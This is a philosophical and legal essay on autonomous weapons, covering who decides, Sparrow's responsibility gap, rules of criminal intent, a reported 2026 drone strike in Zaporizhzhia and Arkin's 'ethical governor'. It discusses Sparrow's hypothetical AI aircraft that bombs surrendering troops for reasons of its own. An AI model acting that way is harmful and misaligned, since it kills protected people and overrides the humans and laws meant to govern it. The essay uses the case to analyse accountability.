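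One thing an army can hand to a machine is a *task*. The sentry's tasks include watching, challenging, aiming and firing, and a machine can do all of them without deciding anything, just as a dishwasher does the washing-up.

Another is *authority*. A manager may allow her assistant to sign contracts worth up to £500. His signature then binds the firm, and he answers to her for how he uses that authority. A gun can't hold authority of this kind, so Baker is right that nobody can give it any. But an attempt to delegate authority can fail and still have effects. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, mention a business executive who cannot give his seven-year-old daughter his decision-making authority in a negotiation. If he signs whichever contract she points at, her pointing still determines which deal the firm gets, and nobody with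 authority has considered the terms.

The last is a *judgement*. Suppose a lecturer with 200 essays to mark runs out of time and grades them by length. She has not delegated her judgement to the word counter, because it hasn't judged anything. But her students can complain that nobody judged their essays, and their complaint is stronger because the word counter can't judge.

Critics of the sentry gun can make the same complaint without saying that the gun decides. To answer them, Baker would have to add that whoever switched the gun to automatic had already made the judgement. This is more plausible on the Korean border than almost anywhere else, because the rule is roughly to shoot anyone who enters and neither surrenders nor gives the code, and an officer can understand exactly what that means. But she has judged intruders as a class, and may never have considered a defector who can't raise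 both hands to surrender because he is carrying his daughter.

Schwarz and Renic's objection that a machine takes over a human role is of this kind. They point out that someone may believe that only people can feel the moral weight of killing and still not believe that the machine makes up its mind. They also doubt that software can do the whole job. They object to Heller's view that recognising surrender involves "little more than object recognition", and cite research showing that computers struggle to recognise human actions when the camera angle, frame rate or weather varies. Sparrow describes a harder case in *Robots and Respect*. The law protects a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight, even if he has made no sign of surrender, but a robot may be unable to tell him from a soldier lying in ambush.

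The critics still need a reason why this role should stay with a person, because replacing a person with a machine is not wrong in itself. Machines replaced lift attendants without much moral loss.

### Authority and the fresh decision

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, argues that people cannot legitimately give an automated process the authority to initiate lethal force. He begins with how hard the law of war is to apply. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack. Under the Red Cross's guidelines, the civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to help one side at the other's expense. To apply these tests, an attacker has to understand the tactical situation and what the person is trying to do. Asaro concludes that the law requires people to deliberate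 rather than just carry out a calculation.

Asaro then compares killing in war with a trial. He says the right to due process is essentially a right to question whether a rule is appropriate in the circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. A court can automate tasks that help the judge, but she must still consider the evidence herself. Asaro would not accept a machine in her place, however well it performed. He wants a treaty to require an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". Christof Heyns similarly demands that a human being decide anew each time.

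Both demands apply even if the gun decides nothing. Asaro counts a system as autonomous if it can initiate lethal force without a person's specific, conscious and deliberate decision. He also says that people must not delegate the authority "or capability" to initiate such force, and even a landmine can have that capability. Baker's argument therefore does not refute Asaro's main claim. It does count against the founding statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro wrote with Sharkey and two others. That statement says machines should not be allowed to "make the decision to kill people".

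The comparison with a trial is weaker than the point about the law. A defendant gets a hearing, while an enemy soldier in a trench gets none, whether a person or a machine shoots him. The most a human sentry can do for the defector is ask whether the rule fits his case, and the sentry needs more than a key to do even that. Asaro says the person must have enough time, training and information, and that someone who approves a stream of targets under pressure may be no better than an automaton. A soldier with two seconds and a blurred thermal image may be no more able than the gun to tell whether the man is carrying a child or a weapon.

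Heller replies that soldiers seldom deliberate before killing in the way that Asaro and Heyns want. Schwarz and Renic quote him as saying that, in complying with the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He lists many biases, including overconfidence, stereotyping and the tendency to see what one expects, and doubts that training removes them in complex situations. Velez-Green similarly says that the guards on the border can be exhausted, afraid or eager for revenge. A conscript who has heard for a year that every intruder is a commando may shoot the defector at once, and it is hard to see what the defector gains from a human having made a fresh decision.

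Asaro answers that people can be made to perform as badly as machines, but that this is no reason to lower the standard. He is right about the standard, but his answer is less useful to a general who has to choose between this conscript and this gun. If the gun made far fewer mistakes, more people would die with the conscript on guard, and Asaro's principle would still require the general to choose the conscript.

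It is unclear whether the gun would make fewer mistakes. Schwarz and Renic complain that Heller takes manufacturers at their word. For example, his evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones includes a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video. The product in the video scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels, so the figure is little evidence of how well a machine would perform on a border at night.

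### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow looks for an objection that would hold even if the gun made no mistakes. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that people must treat one another as persons even in war, so an attack on an enemy must be aimed at him as a subject. This requires a kind of relationship between attacker and target. Sparrow says this relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies. Killing someone without that relationship would, in his view, be deeply disrespectful. So far, the objection depends only on the absence of a human decision.

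Sparrow then raises a difficulty for himself, in the remark Heller quotes about the robot as a tool. If an officer is the one who kills, the relationship would hold between her and her victims. It may not matter that she doesn't know who they are, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know either.

Sparrow has argued elsewhere that a sophisticated machine might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interfere with the "transmission" of the officer's intention. This version of the argument does require the machine to decide, at least in some sense stronger than selecting a target. He concedes that some of the weapons in development probably have no agency at all, and a gun that treats every human shape as an enemy surely has none either.

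Skerker and colleagues doubt that even a much more sophisticated machine could sever the relationship between the officer and the victim. To do so, the machine would probably have to be a full moral agent. But a full moral agent could recognise the victim as a person, so the victim would still have the relationship that Nagel requires, but with the machine instead of the officer.

They still think there is something wrong with autonomous killing, and offer a different explanation, based on what soldiers owe each other:

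1. Soldiers who enlist can be thought of as giving up, towards enemy soldiers, their right not to be attacked. The enemy soldiers do the same in return.
2. One can give up a right in this way only to someone who can bear duties, which requires understanding the value of a human life.
3. No machine understands that, so soldiers have not given up this right to machines.
4. An officer's permission to kill does not include permission to outsource the killing to something that the enemy has given no such permission.

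They compare the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's private papers but may not send them to another firm.

An accountant may put the client's figures into a calculator, so the comparison leaves open whether the sentry gun is more like the other firm or more like the calculator. An anonymous referee put a similar problem to Skerker and colleagues as a dilemma. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is just a tool a person uses to kill, and nobody has outsourced anything. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it after all.

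They accept the first half, which seems to put the SGR-A1 outside their objection. They argue against the second that a machine that isn't a moral agent might still follow the rules better than soldiers do, because it would make fewer factual mistakes and react faster. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why greater accuracy would make a machine more than a means, since a calculator that never makes a mistake is still a tool. Their objection therefore depends on the weapon "targeting" people in a sense that requires more than selection but less than moral agency, and they don't clearly define that sense.

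Sparrow's fallback argument avoids this problem by appealing to convention, which partly determines what counts as respectful treatment. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, even though it causes him no suffering. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and takes this as evidence that using them expresses a similar contempt. This argument doesn't depend on whether the machine, or even the officer, makes a decision. Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

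The hostility may also rest on a mistake. If people recoil because they imagine a robot making up its mind to kill them, they are making the error that Heller attributes to the critics, and a clear explanation of thresholds and target profiles might change their reaction. Sparrow could reply that the convention about corpses survives even though nobody thinks corpses have feelings. But it is hard to tell whether the convention about autonomous weapons would survive too from a survey of people who may never have heard how such weapons work.

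### The power not to shoot

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, rejects the argument from dignity, at least for killing soldiers. He argues that a person makes the *macro-choice* to attack enemy combatants when programming the weapon, while the weapon may make the *micro-choice* of one combatant over another. He doesn't think the micro-choice violates anyone's dignity. Like Heller, he compares it with artillery, since a mortar shell also kills whoever happens to be near where it lands.

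Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons remove a person's chance to refuse to kill. Soldiers ordered to shoot have often held their fire. Once an autonomous weapon has selected someone, it will attack, and nobody is present to reconsider. Leveringhaus describes this as replacing human agency with "artificial agency", but the argument requires only that no person can still refuse, whether or not the machine has any agency.

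A machine can also hold its fire. The SGR-A1 reportedly recognises raised hands. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay not endorsed by the committee, imagines a missile that steers away and disarms itself when it detects people near its target. The essay grants that this missile would in effect be deciding whether to kill, but would still seem better than one without the feature. Anyone who objects to every machine that "decides" whether to kill would have to object to this missile too.

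But both machines hold their fire because of a rule, while a soldier at the key can decide not to shoot even when the rules call for it. He might not press the key, for example, if he sees that the intruder is about seventeen and plainly lost. Leveringhaus appeals to pity, empathy and mercy. He accepts that enemy combatants have no right to be spared, but says it can still be better not to kill someone whom one is permitted to kill.

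For the same reason, he does not think the argument supports an absolute ban. Since no one's rights are at stake, saving many lives could outweigh the loss of this power, and his argument only raises the standard that autonomous weapons have to meet. He also acknowledges that some existing arrangements leave little of this power, because a supervisor may have almost no time to override a machine.

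Heller's worry about human discretion applies here, because a soldier who is free to spare people is usually also free to shoot people he shouldn't. A sentry gun can leave him the first freedom while removing the second. If it fires only when the software has found no sign of surrender and a soldier has also pressed the key, he can prevent a killing that the rule allows, but his anger or fear can't cause one that the rule forbids. This works only if he has no manual mode that bypasses the software and has enough time to look. The army would also have to accept that some snipers will get away while he looks.

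## An unlawful bombing with no pilot: who answers for it

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an unlawful bombing after which investigators would not know whom to question. An aircraft with no crew, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft made no targeting error, received its orders correctly, and attacked with full knowledge of the situation. It also had reasons for attacking. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or meant to frighten the troops who were watching. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

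Sparrow stipulates that this aircraft makes a reasoned choice, which no torpedo or sentry gun does. He asks who should be tried for the bombing and concludes that it would be unfair to try any of the candidates, which would leave a responsibility gap.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow thinks nobody can fight a just war unless someone can answer for the deaths in it. He says that killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are already objectionable for that reason.

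The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the air force that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it anyway took on the risk. Sparrow mainly argues that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares the programmers to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home.

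The officer who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate. Armies hold an artillery officer responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she ordered her crew to fire. Sparrow agrees that this is fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable. But he thinks his aircraft is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, a court that convicted the officer who sent it would be punishing her for a choice she didn't control.

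The remaining candidate is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way we would take seriously. Dismantling the aircraft would be punishment only if we would owe it compensation after learning that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A machine to which we could owe compensation would be a person. Sending it to war would then be no better than sending a soldier, and the army would have lost its reason for building it.

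Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. A twelve-year-old with a rifle makes choices that the adults who armed him don't fully control, but he doesn't understand enough to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, intelligent weapons will likewise be too autonomous for their users to be responsible for what they do, but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. An army could still decide to blame the officer every time, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer. He also thinks it would be unfair to the dead if nobody were blamed.

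His case against blaming the officer is the weakest part of the argument. Although she did not control the aircraft's choice, she controlled whether it flew. If she knew that it might come to treat prisoners as a burden, and sent it where troops were likely to surrender, she risked their lives. She may well be guilty of recklessness, though not of deciding to kill them.

Sparrow's argument does not cover weapons that merely find or follow a target on their own, as existing ones did in 2007. He says these raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He leaves open how autonomous a machine would have to be for the officer to escape blame.

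### Robillard's dilemma

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) thinks it is incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. He presents this as a dilemma in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, like any person who contributed to the harm. If it isn't, the people who built and used it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise.

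Sometimes none of them could have foreseen the harm. Robillard calls this a genuine accident, which leaves nobody to blame but is no more troubling than any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

Robillard regards a weapon that is not an agent as a kind of institution. He says it makes no moral difference whether software or office workers carry out a set of decision procedures. When a benefits office wrongly cuts off someone's pension, an inquiry looks for the people who wrote the rule, applied it and ignored the complaints. Robillard fears that talk of a responsibility gap will excuse designers and officers from this sort of inquiry.

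This is good advice, but following it may not identify a culprit. A commenter on the post pointed out that many people can be involved between the first training run and the shot, each with only a slight connection to the result. Even if somebody is responsible in principle, nobody may be able to work out who, or to what degree.

The dilemma depends on the premise that anything that genuinely decides is responsible for its decisions. Small children are a counterexample. Suppose a four-year-old is angry with her baby brother and drops a toy down a well, choosing that toy because he loves it. She acted for a reason, but no sensible person would hold her fully responsible, and her father, who had gone to answer the door, did nothing wrong. Animals are a less certain case because people disagree about whether they act for reasons, but a dog that runs past one visitor to bite another has in some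 sense chosen its victim, and no one thinks the dog is guilty.

Robillard could reply that the girl isn't an agent in the morally relevant sense, since he defines such an agent as one able to bear responsibility. But then, if her father couldn't have foreseen what she would do, Robillard has to call the loss of the toy an accident, which is wrong because she did it on purpose.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give a much graver example, the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. They say that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one is fully morally responsible for it. Sparrow's uneasy region therefore seems to exist in morality, although an English court held the boys legally responsible and convicted them of murder.

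However, Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers fall into a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda, armed them and led them into attacks on civilians. Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed, whatever choices the children made. Even when a task is legitimate, it is negligent to give it to someone who isn't competent to do it. A man who hands a learner the car keys and stays at home can't excuse himself by saying that the learner could nearly drive. Simpson and Müller say the same of anyone who sends a nearly autonomous robot to war.

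This is a strong reply to Sparrow's comparison, but Kony is an easy case because he wanted the killings. Suppose instead that the air force has tested its aircraft in 10,000 simulated surrenders, and the aircraft spared everyone each time. If the tests resembled real war, the rate of unlawful attacks is probably below about 3 in 10,000. An officer who relies on that record is hardly negligent. If the aircraft then bombs some prisoners for a reason of its own, perhaps nobody is to blame.

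Robillard would have to treat the bombing like a jammed bomb release, and the prisoners' families could fairly reply that a jammed bomb release doesn't choose whom to kill. But it is hard to see why that difference would make the officer's order wrong. If she may accept a 3-in-10,000 chance that an ordinary malfunction will kill prisoners, she can presumably accept the same chance that the aircraft will choose to kill them. Sparrow needs another reason why the responsibility gap itself, rather than the size of the risk, rules the weapon out.

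### What kind of agent a weapon could be

On several accounts of agency, a machine might decide things without being responsible for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's is the least demanding. A person playing against a chess program can predict its next move far more quickly by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed that its queen is in danger than by working from its code. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. In his view, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in enough detail really does have beliefs and desires.

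Pilots take this stance when they release flares to make a heat-seeking missile "think" it has found an engine. But the missile's behaviour is so simple that its design explains it about as well as a belief would. Sparrow's aircraft would qualify much more easily, since someone could better predict what it does next by supposing that it dislikes guarding prisoners.

In an essay on HAL, the computer that murders astronauts in the film *2001*, Dennett argued that responsibility requires not only beliefs and desires but also higher-order states, such as beliefs about one's own desires. He saw little sign of these in the chess computer Deep Blue. By his standard, a weapon could therefore have beliefs and desires and still not be open to blame, the combination that Robillard rejects.

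Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended that combination in 2004. For them, an agent is a system that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which plays a leading part in something morally important because it saves lives. But the dog experiences the work as a game, and nobody thinks it morally responsible. They would say that such an agent is *accountable*, meaning it is the source of the good or harm, but not *responsible*.

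An air force that accepted this account would identify the aircraft as the source of the bombing and then modify, ground or destroy it to prevent another bombing, not to punish it. This would leave open whether a person is also to blame. Floridi and Sanders add that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. Someone who sees only a program's behaviour may find that it changes its own rules, while someone who can read the code sees a fixed procedure for changing them. Heller, who says that weapons only carry out their programming, describes them at the level of the code.

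In 2021, Christian List compared artificial agents with group agents such as companies and courts. A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three officers will approve an attack only if a convoy is military and no civilians are near it. They vote on each condition separately. Ahmed thinks both conditions hold. Brown thinks the convoy is military but sees civilians. Clark sees no civilians but thinks the convoy is carrying food. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the attack goes ahead, although only Ahmed thinks it should.

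This complicates Robillard's comparison with an office. He uses it to trace responsibility back to people, but an office can reach a decision that can't be inferred from its members' views, which is one reason to hold a company responsible as well as its staff. List tentatively extends the idea to machines. On his account, a machine could be fit to bear responsibility if it faced a morally significant choice, could understand and assess what was at stake, and had control over what it did. No weapon that compares images with a target profile comes close to meeting the second condition.

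For systems like that, List suggests regulators forbid high-stakes uses unless someone has accepted liability beforehand. This treats a responsibility gap as something people can close by agreement, much as a firm accepts liability for its products whether or not it was careless. That is sensible for compensation, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow if the person who accepted liability went to prison for a bombing she had taken every care to avoid.

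### Fair shares of risk

Simpson and Müller think the argument about blame distracts from a more important question, which is whether the people at risk from these weapons have a fair complaint. They start with the example of bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it ought to have, because the money needed to make it survive everything would do more good elsewhere. The builder is responsible if the bridge collapses in ordinary traffic because he put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is responsible if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years.

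Killer robots would have a tolerance level too. Public authorities would have to set it, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed to do their part could be to blame for a civilian death. But if the right level allowed, say, one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, some civilians would die without anyone having done wrong. Simpson and Müller accept that no one would be to blame for these deaths, and think this is permissible if the risk is fair to the civilians who bear it.

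To explain what makes it fair, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 of them will die. A government can change the risks in one of these ways:

| What the government does | Risk of death afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halves everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Protects most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
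| Helps everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| Cuts everyone's risk to a quarter | 1 in 2 million for all | 10 |

If a government could choose between halving everyone's risk of death and protecting most people at the expense of a few, the second policy might save more lives. But if it made a million people five times more likely to die, they could object that they had been endangered for the benefit of others. Nobody could make that objection if everyone's risk fell, even unequally. Simpson and Müller say killer robots would lower everyone's risk in this way if they endangered enemy civilians less than human soldiers would. Both the civilians and the army's own soldiers would be safer, though the soldiers would gain more because they would stay at home. On this view, robots that put civilians at greater risk would be impermissible,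 and even the safer ones would have to be as safe as technology allows.

This is the right comparison, but an army could pass the test on average and fail it for particular people. A drone that looks for long metal cylinders might kill fewer civilians overall than artillery but increase the danger to anyone living next to a gas tank.

The number of attacks matters as well. Suppose that artillery kills 2 civilians per attack and a drone kills 1. If drones are so cheap that the army launches 300 drone attacks instead of 100 artillery attacks, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. Simpson and Müller would count this increase against the drones because they compare the total risk from each kind of force, not just the accuracy of each drone.

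They also discuss only the risk to non-combatants, since combatants have no complaint about being attacked. But Sparrow's prisoners have surrendered, so they do have a complaint, and a tolerance level would need to protect them too.

### What a court would have to prove

Sparrow's case is easier to classify as a crime than to prosecute. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to kill a combatant who has surrendered. But under Article 30, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. A person intends conduct if she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way.

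The officer meant to send the aircraft but did not mean it to bomb prisoners, so her guilt depends on whether she knew it would. The court's judges have read the phrase "in the ordinary course of events" as requiring virtual certainty. If she knew that the aircraft attacks surrendering troops in 1 encounter out of 100, she knew of a serious risk, but an attack was far from certain.

Her general may be in a different position. If he orders 500 missions that each carry this risk, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unlawful bombing is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. He can be virtually certain that prisoners will die. It is unclear whether this would be enough to convict him, because prosecutors would charge him with killing a particular group of prisoners, and he didn't know which group it would be. The verdict could depend on the distinction between a class and its particular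 members, which also mattered for torpedoes.

*Recklessness*, consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, is a lower standard. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. By that standard, a court might convict an officer who, without good reason, used a weapon known to be prone to attacking protected people. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly refused to read recklessness into Article 30.

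Under the rule of command responsibility in Article 28, a military commander can be guilty if she should have known that her forces were about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. Prosecutors need not show that she actually knew. But her forces must have committed a crime, and a weapon without a guilty mind can't commit one. The rule is more useful when a human subordinate misuses the weapon, for example when a captain sends it against a village and his colonel does nothing to stop him.

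In 2021 Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined whether the crime of attacking civilians can cover people who deploy an autonomous weapon while aware that it may hit civilians. She later studied the liability of people who fail to stop such a weapon. The question of intent creates a difficulty for Heller's rule-execution argument, because a person can make the decision behind an attack without being guilty of the result. If the software mistakes a tractor for an enemy tank, the officer who chose tanks as targets did not intend to attack the farmer, and a court that requires intent would have to acquit her.

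States are easier to hold to account because nobody has to prove what an officer was thinking. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This closes part of the legal gap, but the victims' relatives would not learn from a payment who chose to run the risk, or why.

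### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 are a real case to compare with Sparrow's imagined one. It is uncertain how much the drone decided for itself, partly because much of the evidence comes from other drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage from the drone that killed the three people and from others that struck the city. Officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode. Each contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone.

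Other reports make the finding more plausible. Three days before the strike, Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes that version as carrying only a camera and a computer, which handle navigation, the search for a target and the final dive. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says Russian forces had also used another AI-driven model, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who know the wreckage best but belong to one side of the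 war.

Such drones may have killed people before. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

If the Ukrainian account of 6 July is right, people picked the particular petrol station and the time, and trained the software on the kinds of object it should attack, which is far more than a Harpy's crew decides. The machine probably chose only which object at the station to hit. If the drone hit the apartment building instead, nobody had chosen that target. Officials said that day that a drone had struck the station's grounds, according to RegioNews's *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), which then reported two dead and nine injured.

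As far as anyone has reported, the drone did not revise its aims or weigh reasons, so unlike Sparrow's aircraft, it belongs with the weapons he treats like artillery. Robillard would send investigators straight to the people behind it. Whoever decided that petrol stations in a city were acceptable targets either interpreted the laws of war or ignored them. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) said that such attacks leave that interpretation to machines, but software that looks for propane tanks does not interpret law.

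A prosecutor would therefore begin with that person. If the station was not a military objective, and those who chose it knew this, they committed a war crime by directing an attack at it. It wouldn't matter which tank the software picked. Prosecutors would not have to prove that those who chose the station intended anyone to die, because this crime does not require a death. The International Criminal Court could try Russians for it, since Ukraine joined the court in January 2025.

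If the station was a lawful target, perhaps because it fuelled military vehicles, the case is harder, because prosecutors would have to show that the attackers knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Earlier attacks that day are one piece of evidence. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) quotes the head of the regional administration as saying that Russian forces had been hitting the city's petrol stations since morning, and that one strike had already hurt several people. RegioNews places the fatal strike in the evening. A commander who followed the news would have known by then that there were civilians at the pumps, but it is harder to show he was virtually certain that another strike would kill civilians.

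Ukrainian investigators opened a case for violating the laws of war combined with intentional killing. They may find intent easier to prove than prosecutors in The Hague would, because Ukrainian criminal law also treats a killing as intentional when someone foresees the death and knowingly allows it without wanting it. They would still have to identify the operator and his commanders, who are on the other side of a front line.

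The software might help investigators show intent. If Ukrainian experts read this drone's code correctly, somebody trained it to attack propane tanks. That is a better record of what the makers wanted to hit than a gun crew normally leaves, since an artillery officer can claim he was aiming at a truck behind the station. Sparrow's problem would be more likely to arise if a drone of this type flew past the station and struck an oxygen tank behind a clinic. Even then, investigators would first want to know how often the drone had mistaken oxygen tanks for propane tanks in testing, and who had seen the results.

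## Arkin's "ethical governor" and language models: whether a machine can weigh reasons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers could build a weapon that estimates how many civilians an attack might kill and holds its fire when the expected harm is too great. In 2009 he and two colleagues described a prototype, which ran only in simulation. They called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

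### One attack, step by step

The governor does not look for targets. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can only modify or block the proposal. Once people have authorised the mission and accepted responsibility for it, the program works like this:

1. It checks that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the required level before the mission.
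2. It goes through a list of prohibitions, which programmers have drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
4. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release position that does the least harm without breaking a prohibition. If the harm still exceeds a set limit, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

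People have to supply the obligation in step 3, which an article in Communications of the ACM calls "human-generated". The limit in step 4 comes from a table that allows no collateral damage for the least important targets and a high level for the most important.

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The targeting software identified the convoy and proposed an attack. No rule prohibited the attack, and the order to engage convoys required it. The researchers had rated the military necessity of such targets at 2 out of 5, a rating for which the table allows only low collateral damage.

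The governor began with a 500-pound bomb, which had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20% for a missile. The researchers made these figures up for the demonstration. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, and found one that spared both. The bomb might still kill whoever was in the taxi, but the governor allowed the attack.

The program worked out where to release the bomb, and no person had considered this taxi. But the program did not judge that destroying a few vehicles was worth a taxi driver's life. If anyone made that judgement, it was whoever wrote the table entry that allows low damage for a target rated 2. Heller could cite the governor as a machine that only executes rules, and Arkin might not object. He has written that, to a roboticist, autonomy simply means delegating decision-making to a machine that a human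 has programmed beforehand.

### Names that promise too much

Noel Sharkey, the professor of artificial intelligence who wants a human to deliberate before every attack, thinks the governor solves the wrong problem. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls choosing the least harmful weapon and aim the "easy proportionality problem". The US military already had software for that, nicknamed "bugsplat". If a target stands near a school with 200 children, such software might find a bomb that kills only 50 of them. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, which depends on what the attack would achieve and whether it would turn the local population against the army. The governor does answer the hard problem, but only by comparing an importance rating with a limit, both of which people supplied.

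The governor also depends on other software to describe the scene. In another of the simulations, the aircraft spotted enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because of a rule that protects cultural landmarks. The rule applies when two statements are true, which the programmers named "TargetDiscriminated" and "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". The governor itself cannot tell a cemetery from a car park. If the recognition software mistook a wedding party for enemy troops, the governor would still treat "TargetDiscriminated" as true. Arkin's team openly assumed that engineers would eventually make recognition accurate.

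Sharkey objects mainly to such names. He borrows the term *wishful mnemonics* from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who worried about researchers who label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

Arkin also proposed giving weapons a form of guilt, a single number that rises whenever the weapon breaks a rule. When the number passes a maximum, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey says that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name, and compares the mechanism to a thermostat in a care home. The home's owner turns down the heating to save money until the residents develop hypothermia, and the law then forces him to install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. The thermostat protects the residents, but nobody would call it ethical, or say that it behaved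 unethically if somebody changed the setting.

Heller accuses critics of autonomous weapons of mistaking machines for people. Sharkey is one of the best-known of those critics, and he makes the same accusation against people who defend the weapons. He says a robot has no agency, "moral or otherwise", and that this is one reason to keep lethal decisions with people. (This is consistent with the ICRAC founding statement that he helped to write only if "decision" in the statement means something like selection.)

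Sharkey's complaint about names is a weaker objection to the device itself. A weapon that checks for hospitals is safer than the same weapon without the check, whatever its makers call it. He worries that a politician who hears that a robot can feel guilt may be more willing to approve it. That is plausible, but he doesn't document the effect.

### Whether anyone can write judgement down as rules

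Better sensors would remove some of Sharkey's objections. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) look for objections that would hold however good the technology became. They don't oppose military robots in general. Strawser argued in 2010 that an army fighting a just war should use remotely piloted drones to keep its own people out of danger (recounted in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blog of the APA, 2022).

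One of their objections concerns rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a critical essay on their work, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce it to such a list.
3. So no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

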